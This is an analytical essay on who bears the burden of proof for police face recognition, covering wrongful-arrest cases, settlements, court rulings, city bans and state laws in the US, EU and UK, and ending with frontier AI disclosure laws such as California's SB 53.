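Even with a lawyer, a person may not be able to find out how face recognition was used in their arrest. Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, sued in June 2026 over his arrest two years earlier. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) identified FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff, as the source of the match, and included the sheriff among the defendants. A month later, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) dropped the sheriff and no longer named the system the police had searched. It describes the quality of the picture, and what the investigating officer was told about the other candidates, only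 "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet confirm.

### Robert Williams, from search to settlement

In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition software returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up that included Williams's picture to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and the contractor picked Williams. A magistrate signed a warrant, and police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his family.

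Williams learned about the face recognition search by luck. When detectives showed him the still during questioning, he pointed out that it looked nothing like him, and one of them said the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, he might have blamed only the witness.

Williams sued in April 2021. His main claims, summarised in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, were that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application and that the city had no face recognition policy at the time. The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted rules that would have stopped the case against Williams at several points. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with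 Prejudice* (2024) sets out the rules.

| What happened to Williams | What Detroit's rules now require |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Police may search only for suspects in homicides, robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults and the most serious home invasions |
| Police built a line-up around the match | A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect |
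| The witness had seen only a video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up |
| Police got a warrant with a match and a line-up | Police need further independent, reliable evidence |
| The magistrate did not have the full facts | Police must attach a report on the match to any warrant request |

The rule about line-ups addresses a way that face recognition can mislead witnesses. When the software picks the wrong person, it picks someone who looks like the culprit. Police then place that suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people chosen because they resemble the suspect. The fillers may look less like the culprit than the suspect does, so a witness who remembers the culprit well is likely to choose the suspect. In a brief in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2023, the ACLU (2024) argues that such an identification is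 inherently suggestive and not reliable enough to justify an arrest.

Suppose half of the software's leads are right, and a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent stranger only 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance that the lead is right from 50% to 89%. But if the innocent person is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 57%. An officer who treats the line-up as independent of the software's match will think the case is much stronger than it is.

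The report on the match lets the magistrate judge how reliable the match is. It must include the original picture and any edited version, and list anything that makes the match less reliable, such as poor light or a turned head. It must also give the date of the matched photograph, and the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database. A match to a ten-year-old photograph but not to one from last year is a reason for doubt. Police must send the report to the prosecutor whenever they bring charges in a case that involved face recognition at any stage.

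Detroit also agreed to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a match, and to notify prosecutors where there was no independent evidence. This is the most useful duty for people who don't know they were harmed, because the police have to look for them. But the agreement requires the police to notify only the prosecutor, not the person they arrested.

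The report's form records how many candidates the software returned, but not who they were. Police must keep their search logs for at least one year, which is too short because Williams sued about two years after the search that named him, and Dillon took two and a half. The court can enforce the agreement only until June 2028. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the rules "best-in-the-nation" for police who insist on using the technology, but it also calls any police use "deeply problematic".

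### How many people

By late 2026, police in the United States were publicly known to have wrongly arrested at least 16 people, and probably 17, after a false face recognition match. Yu and Wessler named 14 in April. Jalil Richardson's case became public in June, and the ACLU then put the total at 15. Neither count includes the sixteenth, Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man called "Nick" who appears to be the seventeenth. The Federation of American Scientists had a lower count, with at least nine cases documented as of March 2026.

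Cases often take a long time to become public. The table lists six, with dates from the ACLU of Florida's complaint and the evidence that the ACLU says should have warned the police.

| Person and police force | Arrest | First public report | Evidence pointing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results |
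| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Kimberlee Williams, three Maryland counties | June 2021 | April 2026 | Social media posts tagged to Oklahoma |
| Randal Quran Reid, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | Had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | Eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

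The complaint gives both the date of the arrest and the date it became public for 12 cases. The delay ranges from two months to almost five years, and in half of the cases it was more than nine months. Some arrests from 2025 and 2026 have therefore probably not become public yet.

The known cases may also be unusual. Richardson, Reid, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman arrested on behalf of North Dakota police, all lived far from the crimes, which made it easier for them to prove their innocence. Someone who lived a mile from the crime and was alone at the time would find it much harder, and might plead guilty to a lesser charge, in which case the police would record the false match as a solved case.

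The people known to be affected are also no longer all Black. In January 2024 the ACLU could say that every publicly known case involved a Black person. Yu and Wessler now say that most do, and they mention several white people, including Kimberlee Williams.

Nobody can turn the count of known wrongful arrests into an error rate, because American police don't systematically report their searches or the results. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, that system would cause about 10 a year. The roughly 15 known cases nationwide since 2019 are compatible with that rate if most cases stay hidden, but they are also compatible with a much lower one. The number of correct arrests that police would not have made without the software is just as uncertain.

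### Jacksonville

Three of the cases that became public or reached court in 2026 involve the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida. Dillon's case began in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in nearby Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. According to the complaint, an officer photographed the security video on a computer screen, and a sergeant in the sheriff's office apparently used those photographs for the face recognition search. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features." Like Amazon's scores, this figure measured similarity, not the probability that Dillon was the man.

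The investigating officer had good reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Number plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. Dillon also told the officer by phone that he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The warrant application mentioned none of this. It gave the 93% figure and said that the manager had picked Dillon from a line-up. Police arrested him in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors later dropped the case. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but many concern documents the court can check.

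Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. The sheriff's office had him brought to Jacksonville over a car theft and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026 after he produced time sheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina, Common Dreams reports. By then he had lost his job, his car and his home, according to Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida*.

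The ACLU's lawsuit from that year is Dillon's. The ACLU also sent letters to three Maryland police forces on behalf of Kimberlee Williams, asking for compensation and policy changes. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Lipps, who spent six months in jail, sued in September.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his claim against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless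 they broke clearly established law. Osorio still has to prove his case, but if other courts agree with the ruling, officers will find it harder to argue that nobody had told them a match was not enough for an arrest.

### What the police say

Police departments mostly reply that a match is only a lead and that these arrests were failures of investigation. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy* that he would probably "kick you out of my office" for offering a match as grounds for an arrest. The evidence in the table supports his point. However poor the software was, detectives could have avoided the mistakes by checking where Reid lived or waiting for Parks's fingerprint results.

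But a written rule that a match is only a lead has not been enough. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule more than a year before the search for Dillon, and according to Osorio's complaint, so did Florence. The Jacksonville Beach rule did not specify what further evidence an officer needed or what to tell the magistrate. Guariglia cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that officers routinely ignored such rules and arrested the software's top match without investigating further.

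The rule also makes it easy for each agency to blame another. Waters said he could not comment on the Jacksonville Beach investigation. The Jacksonville Beach police said the state attorney's office decides on warrants, and that office would only confirm that Dillon had been cleared. But nothing connected Dillon with the crime until the sheriff's office ran a search and reported a 93% match. The software picked out a man 300 miles away, and bad detective work then left the mistake uncorrected.

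Police also argue, rightly, that critics should count the crimes that face recognition helps to solve. The evidence for those benefits consists mostly of individual successes and of totals such as the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests with live cameras in a year. That total is good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but one can learn little from it about American searches of stored photographs, which usually start with a poor picture of an unknown person.

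Detroit's rules should produce some better evidence. Every week the police must tell the city's Board of Police Commissioners how many searches they ran, for which crimes, and how many produced a lead. But the search that led police to Robert Williams would have counted as producing a lead. The police must also evaluate the technology each year and report how many investigations it assisted, although the rules don't define "assisted". A more useful report would track the outcome of every search and count how many leads ended in a conviction, how many people the police cleared, and how often other evidence had already identified the suspect.

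### What auditors found at the FBI

An official auditor can demand records that an arrested person can't get. In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the FBI's face recognition searches. The FBI had tested how often its system included the right person in a list of 50 candidates. It had not tested the shorter lists that police could also request, or measured how often searches returned the wrong people. It also had not checked the accuracy of the state systems, including driving-licence databases, that it used for some searches. The GAO recommended that the FBI run these checks and review every year whether the results were accurate enough for the people using them.

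The FBI disagreed that more testing was needed. It argued that its system could not produce false positives, because it returned a list of possible leads and did not identify anyone. It also said that it had no authority to set accuracy standards for state systems.

The first argument, which applies the police's "only a lead" defence to testing, is weak. A list of 20 wrong people is a failed search whatever the FBI calls it, and detectives may investigate all 20. An officer who knew that, say, nine lists in ten did not contain the culprit would trust the top name less. The second argument is better, but the FBI could have tested the state systems, or stopped using those whose accuracy it did not know, without setting standards for anyone. When the GAO reported back to Congress in June 2019, the recommendations on accuracy were still open.

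A 2021 GAO report found that most of the federal agencies that used other organisations' face recognition systems in criminal investigations did not track which systems their employees used. One agency told the auditors that its employees did not use any, then asked its staff and found that they did. If an agency doesn't know that its officers are running searches, it can't tell a court or a defendant about those searches.

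### What defendants can see

American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that could help the defence. In face recognition cases, a court may expect defendants to explain how the records would help before they have seen them. Willie Allen Lynch faced this problem in Jacksonville after police used the face recognition system FACES to identify him as the seller in a $50 drug deal in 2015. Lynch said that the match was wrong and asked for the photographs of the other possible matches. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018, partly because he could not show that the people in those photographs looked like the seller, which he could hardly have done without seeing them.

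A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police investigating a robbery had sent security footage to the New York police, whose analyst suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from line-ups. Arteaga's lawyers asked which software the analyst had used, how often it made mistakes, how the analyst had edited the picture, who the other candidates were and what training the analyst had. The court ordered the prosecution to hand over this information. It reasoned that the case depended on who the robber was, so Arteaga was entitled to test the method that had made him a suspect.

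*Arteaga* imposes a burden of production. The prosecution has to show the defence how the software was used, but it doesn't have to prove that the software is accurate before bringing a case. This is a modest demand, because whoever ran the search should already have most of the information. But the ruling binds only New Jersey's trial courts, and the records in that case belonged to a police force in another state.

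Disclosure also helps only defendants who know to ask for it. The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, cites a *Washington Post* report that police seldom disclose their use of face recognition. Courts could require prosecutors to say in every case, unasked, whether anyone ran a search. Detroit's rule is a step towards this, because the prosecutor at least receives the report. The rule does not help people whom police question or watch because of a false match but never charge, since no prosecutor or judge sees their cases.

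### When a company must have the evidence first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has approached face recognition by asking what evidence a company had before it acted. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable care to prevent harm. The FTC said false matches had led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. It also said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had put low-quality pictures in its database, and had not tracked how often alerts were wrong.

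Rite Aid settled with the FTC and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance in its shops. After that, it would have to test any such system before use and at regular intervals, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The FTC used its own powers to get the company's records, so no customer had to find out which camera had matched them, or with whose photograph. The FTC also treated the lack of testing as part of the offence.

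The FTC went further a year later with IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised its product as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC said the company did not have evidence for these claims. Under a settlement, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or bias without reliable tests to support them.

The FTC only had to show that IntelliVision had made a claim without evidence, not that its software was biased. Similarly, South Wales Police lost in *Bridges* for relying on a vendor's assurance. Someone like Dillon, by contrast, has to prove what went wrong using records that the other side holds. Both FTC cases ended in settlements, though, so no court tested the limits of the agency's theory.

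The same approach could help people whom police wrongly arrest, but only indirectly. The FTC can act against a vendor that misleads police about its software's accuracy, but it generally has no power over the police themselves. It could not, for example, act against an officer who runs accurate software on a photograph of a computer screen.

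## What the law does when proof is missing

The FTC could act against IntelliVision because the company had made a claim it could not support. But disputes over police face recognition often begin with no good evidence on either side and with the cameras already on or off. Laws deal with this situation in four main ways.

| Default rule | If nobody acts | Who has to persuade whom | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
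| Permission by silence | Police may use it | Critics must persuade a court or legislature to stop it | Places with no specific law |
| Permission with conditions | Police may use it once they meet the conditions | Police and vendors must satisfy whoever checks the conditions | Washington State; Virginia, 2022–2026 |
| Moratorium until the legislature acts | Police may not use it | Police must persuade the legislature to pass a law | Virginia, 2021–2022; the federal bill of 2026 |
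| Prohibition with exceptions | Police may not use it outside the listed cases | Police must show that a case fits an exception | European Union, for live use; San Francisco |

### Permission by silence

Where no statute mentions face recognition, police generally rely on their existing powers, as the Court of Appeal allowed in *Bridges*. The United States has no single federal statute on it, and some states and cities limit police use while others allow it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

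Under a 2019 San Francisco ordinance, a city department that wanted surveillance equipment other than face recognition, such as a number plate reader, first had to report on its costs, its risks to civil liberties and any failures other governments had experienced. Without approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, the department could not buy or even borrow the equipment. Neighbouring Berkeley had pioneered this approach in 2018 with a law that required the city, in the words of the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019), to "proactively establish" why a technology was in the public interest.

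In March 2024 San Francisco's voters reversed the default for new police tools. Before the vote, the police could not use a new tool unless the Board approved it. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, they may start using one immediately if they send the Board a policy for it within a year, and may keep using it unless the Board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy. The change did not apply to face recognition, which the city had banned outright.

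### Three cities and their reasons

San Francisco passed that ban in May 2019, the first American city to do so. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's review of its policy to the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green. That mistake began with a number plate reader, not face recognition.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' stated grounds for the ban were discrimination and surveillance. Its *Administrative Code* (2019) ordinance says that face recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", and that the technology will worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live without continuous government monitoring. The ordinance's findings give no error rates and cite no study of the benefits. The police said they were not using face recognition at the time,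 so the Board had no current local results to weigh.

Joel Engardio of Stop Crime SF, who opposed the ban, agreed that nobody should use the technology yet but argued that it would improve, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*. This argument addresses the objection about inaccuracy but not the Board's finding about continuous monitoring.

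Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020, the same month that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM restricted their own sales. Its ordinance cited both racial bias in the software's accuracy and the risk that government face surveillance would discourage free speech. The city's police commissioner had told councillors that he did not want the technology while it was unreliable.

Portland, Oregon, followed in September 2020 by barring its departments from using face recognition. From January 2021, it also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Portland put more weight on inaccuracy than San Francisco had. The part of its code on private businesses cites privacy concerns and vendor tests in which error rates differed by race and sex, and it presents the ban as a safeguard until the city has better policies. A vendor could try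 to answer much of this reasoning with better test results.

### How well the bans work

San Francisco's ban still allows investigators to receive face recognition results in several ways. For example, a department may use a match from another agency if the department did not ask for the match and logs it in an annual report. Boston's ordinance has a similar exception for evidence that others produce without the city's involvement.

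San Francisco's sheriff and district attorney can apparently exempt themselves from the ordinance by certifying that they need a particular technology to investigate or prosecute. They must either explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work or declare that giving the explanation would obstruct it. They can therefore meet this requirement without giving a reason that anyone else could check.

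Some officers also ignored the ban. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces several times to run searches for them, but got no matches. Those requests fell outside the exception, which covers only information that the department did not seek. The true number of requests may be higher than the known number, since officers who break the rule have a reason not to log their requests.

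The city had also weakened enforcement. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the law to let departments keep devices with built-in face recognition, such as phones, and to bar court remedies for violations that the city corrected in time after receiving notice. The limit on remedies is reasonable for an employee's phone, but it does little for someone the police have already searched for with face recognition.

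The ban still has some effect despite the workarounds, because an officer who has to ask a neighbouring force to run a search will probably search far less often than one with their own account. But a city ban controls only the city's own agencies, and a match from another agency is just as likely to be wrong.

### Washington State opens the software to testers

Washington State's law, passed in March 2020 and in force since July 2021, allows face recognition but imposes duties on vendors and agencies. A vendor that supplies an agency must provide an application programming interface, or an equivalent, that lets independent testers' software send pictures to the system and receive results. The testers can then measure accuracy and compare results between groups. If they find a material and unfair difference and share their data and methods with the vendor, the vendor has 90 days to develop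 and carry out a plan to reduce the difference.

This law would have resolved much of the dispute over Rekognition. Amazon had said that NIST could not download its software, but a tester with a suitable connection to the software doesn't need to download it. The ACLU had not shared its data, and the law requires the vendor to respond only if the testers share theirs, so each side has a burden of production.

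However, the law does not require any outsider to run a test or pay for one. A small vendor could sell a product for years without an independent result if no outsider chose to test it. Agencies must test a system in working conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and must publish a report on how they will use it. They need a warrant for live identification in most cases, and a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that justifies an arrest. But the law sets no minimum accuracy, so an agency can comply even if it measures a high error rate, as long as it reports that rate honestly.

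### Virginia's pass mark of 98%

Virginia tried a moratorium first. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021) stopped local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised the technology by name. The ban did not cover the State Police. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reports that legislators from both parties, who had seen the ban as only temporary, replaced it a year later.

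The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allowed police to use algorithms that had shown "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant sets of NIST test images. The algorithms also had to show "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. Police could use them for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a dead body. They could not use them to track people in real time or cite a match as probable cause, but a defendant could use a match as evidence of innocence.

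A true positive rate of 98% is the same as a miss rate of 2%. Neither rate measures how often the software picks the wrong person.

The state's purchasing office had to define a test for the clause. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approved algorithms that reached 98% on at least five of NIST's verification datasets or at least three of its identification datasets. An algorithm could therefore qualify on verification alone, although detectives need identification.

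The identification results have a different problem. The directive labels them "R=1, T=0". In NIST's notation, R=1 means only the top candidate counts, and T=0 means there is no match threshold, so the software always returns a candidate.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in half of them. Software that scores 98% will put the culprit first in 490 searches. In the other 510 it will put an innocent person first, including all 500 in which the culprit isn't in the database. An officer who knows only the 98% figure might expect the top name to be right almost every time, but it would be right less than half the time.

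A pass mark based only on true positives can favour a worse setting. On the National Physical Laboratory's images, the software that British police used would have failed a 98% rule at a threshold of 0.85, where it almost never returned a wrong match, but passed at 0.70, where wrong matches were common, especially for Black women.

Virginia's clause on demographic differences might have excluded the second setting, but neither the act nor the directive defined "minimal". The only error rate named above the list of approved algorithms is the rate of misses, although NIST had found much larger differences between groups in false matches than in misses. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, a summary for training police and prosecutors, describes the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups", which would have been stricter than what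 the act required.

A better rule would have set limits on both misses and false matches for each group, at the threshold police use and on pictures as poor as theirs. The directive did address one problem with earlier tests by telling police to confirm that the vendor was supplying the version that had received the score. It also warned that fair results depended on trained examiners and sound investigations as well as on the algorithm.

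### Four years without data

Virginia's law was also supposed to produce evidence. Police had to record every search, count the leads and the cases closed, and publish a report each year. A state department would then analyse the figures and recommend improvements before the act expired in 2026.

The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had nothing to analyse because no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. When the agency surveyed local and campus police, 151 of the 154 forces with usable answers said they had not used it. The other three had used it without reporting it. Two cited continuing investigations, which the law allowed as a reason to withhold data, and one did not know about the duty to report.

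Virginia's conditions don't seem to have deterred many police forces. Of the 132 that had never considered using face recognition, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 gave no reason, and only eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules. The survey relied on forces' own accounts, but it suggests that most Virginia police saw little need for the technology. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that policing depends on it, though the needs of a small campus force are a poor guide to those of a big city.

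The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026, and the Council's update lists no replacement among that year's new laws. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has returned to the 2021 rule, which bars campus police from using the technology without express authorisation. The 2022 act had changed the section on local police in the same way, so its expiry should have restored the 2021 rule for them too.

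In 2019, California passed a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras. When the ban lapsed at the start of 2023, police regained permission to use the technology, whereas police in Virginia lost permission when that state's law expired. In both states, the expiry clause set years in advance what police could do if the legislature could not agree.

### Why New Orleans changed course

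New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020, after its police admitted they had hidden their use of it from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. In July 2022 the council voted four to two to let the police use it again.

The main argument for the reversal was rising crime. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that homicides in the city had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said that officers needed technology to solve these crimes. The increase was a good reason to look for new methods, but it was not evidence that face recognition would help. It also did not show that the ban had made crime worse, because the ban had been in force for only part of those two years.

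The police could have compared the share of murders they solved before and during the ban, or counted the unsolved cases in which they had a usable picture of a suspect's face. The coalition that EPIC joined told the council that the banned technologies had no demonstrated impact on crime. The police could not easily answer this, because by hiding their searches they had also hidden any successes.

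Improved benchmarks seem to have mattered less. Fox News' *New Orleans reverses facial recognition ban amid surging crime* reports that police officials pointed to measures to ensure accuracy and to a rule against treating a match as probable cause. But after the vote, the mayor stressed taking "dangerous criminals off our streets" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). In Virginia, NIST scores determined the form of the new law but can't fully explain its timing, because NIST had already been publishing such scores for years when the state passed its ban in 2021.

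The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Reuters named increased lobbying by developers, alongside crime, as a reason that bans were under threat. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) presented the New Orleans vote as part of a wider shift. Vendors were lobbying when voters were most worried about violence, so these two reversals cannot show whether lobbying or fear of crime mattered more. Fear of crime is the better supported explanation in New Orleans, where the council limited searches mainly to violent crimes instead of giving vendors a wide market.

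The reversal also produced little evidence in favour of the technology. *Politico* reported in 2023 that most searches in the first year had failed to identify anyone.

Meanwhile, officers were also receiving matches from Project NOLA, a private non-profit camera network that compared passers-by with a watch list and sent possible matches to officers' phones with the person's name and location. The 2022 ordinance barred the use of face recognition to track people in public, and ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* says the alerts seem to conflict with it. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* calls them a clear violation and reports that more than 200 of the network's cameras have face recognition.

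The police superintendent, by then Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after a *Washington Post* story raised questions about their legality, and then asked the council to loosen the rules. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the council put off its decision that September. The network was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. Some people had found the reversal acceptable on the condition that police would search only in particular cases, but that condition had failed without the council voting to change it.

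### Europe's exceptions

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than these American laws to the burden of proof in a courtroom. It prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with three groups of exceptions:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of terrorism
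- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them. In those states, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and ask a judge or an independent authority to approve each use. In an emergency, they can start using the system first and request approval within 24 hours. Approval requires "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary and proportionate.

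The police therefore have to prove to somebody outside the force that they need a particular operation, but they don't have to reach any fixed accuracy rate. The exceptions also cover only people the police are specifically targeting, so a permanent camera like those in Croydon, which compares everyone who passes with a long watch list, would be hard to justify.

The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and was still in force in late 2026. It does not cover searches of stored images after an event, for which the Act has separate and looser rules. Its reach also depends heavily on how governments interpret it. In March 2025 Hungary let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, a change aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Critics said this broke the Act, but that depended partly on whether the system was fast enough to count as live.

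### The American moratorium bill

On 25 September 2026, Democratic members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would stop federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also withhold some grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar moratoriums, keep unlawfully collected information out of court, and let people sue if an agency used their data unlawfully. The sponsors cited a mobile face recognition app used by two immigration agencies, ICE and CBP. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) describes a narrower bill that targets only those two agencies.

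If the bill passed, an agency would have to persuade both houses of Congress, and usually the president, that it should have the technology. The version that Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office announced in June 2020 also required any law lifting the moratorium to name the agencies and purposes it allowed, set minimum accuracy rates, and address accuracy by sex, skin colour and age. The bill did not suggest what the minimum rates should be.

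Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but it has never become law. For now, the burden remains on the sponsors, and federal agencies can continue under their existing powers and rules.

### Britain's proposed watchdog

The British government announced legislation on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to use independently tested technology, with checks for bias by age, sex and race. A specific law will require live deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that doesn't comply.

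Forces would have to produce test results and a reason for each deployment, which goes further than the duty in *Bridges* to look for bias. But the watchdog would have to persuade a judge to stop a force, and the force could presumably keep using its cameras in the meantime. The announcement does not specify how large a difference between groups would fail the test or propose a minimum detection rate.

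The government treats the benefits of face recognition as proven. It cites 173 arrests from the fixed cameras in Croydon and a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the year before. The arrests count in the technology's favour, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence without figures from a similar area that had no cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Whether that is a success depends partly on how people view the other 79 stops, which led to no such arrest.

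The Home Office also says that a new algorithm for searching stored images is "highly accurate and without bias" and that forces can start using it in 2027. Police chiefs had known about the bias in the existing software since September 2024, and a rule suspending biased tools would have given forces a strong reason to replace it sooner.

### Whether a ban only moves the burden

Supporters of bans sometimes present them as a modest measure that makes whoever wants the technology back prove their case, without settling the question for good. This fairly describes the European rule, under which a police force can bring evidence to a judge, who must decide. It partly fits the 2020 moratorium bill, which listed what a law allowing the technology would have to contain.

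The idea of a burden of proof does not fit the city bans well, because the bans made supporters of face recognition win a vote rather than prove something. A burden of proof requires somebody who will hear the evidence and a standard for judging it. A San Francisco police chief with excellent test results can ask the Board of Supervisors to repeal the ban, but the Board need not hold a hearing or explain a refusal. In New Orleans, by contrast, supporters needed four votes and got them without showing that the technology would solve more murders.

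When San Francisco adopted its ban, its Board found that the dangers outweighed the benefits without measuring either. The New Orleans council later assumed that the benefits were worth having, also without measuring them. Legislatures are entitled to do this because how much surveillance a city should accept is partly a question of values. But a council that wants evidence to affect its decision has to specify in the law what evidence would change its mind and who will judge that evidence.

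A city could, for example, ban live face recognition cameras but promise a public hearing and a vote if an independent trial met published limits on misses and false alarms for every group. People who object to surveillance itself could still argue for keeping the ban, and the council could agree. San Francisco's code has no such provision. Departments that own devices with built-in face recognition must certify every year that they have followed the restrictions, but no department can apply for permission to use the technology.

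## Who must prove what for frontier AI today

San Francisco's police cannot apply for permission to use face recognition. By contrast, neither the American state laws on frontier AI nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers do have to supply some evidence about safety, and the rules differ on who checks it and who can see it.

### Publishing, reporting, auditing and approval

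A law can give a developer four duties. A duty to publish requires the developer to describe its safety rules and tests in public, but nobody has to check them. A duty to report requires it to tell the government when something has gone wrong. A duty to be audited requires it to let an outsider check its claims. Only a duty to obtain approval keeps a model off the market until the developer has persuaded somebody that the model is safe enough. The first three are closer to burdens of production, and a developer can meet all of them with a model that nobody else considers safe.

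California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes the first two duties. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

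SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To enforce this rule, California must show that a statement was false or misleading, whereas the FTC needed to show only that IntelliVision's claims were unsupported. The law also excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The developer also writes the framework that the law requires it to follow, which gives it a reason to publish weaker rules. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

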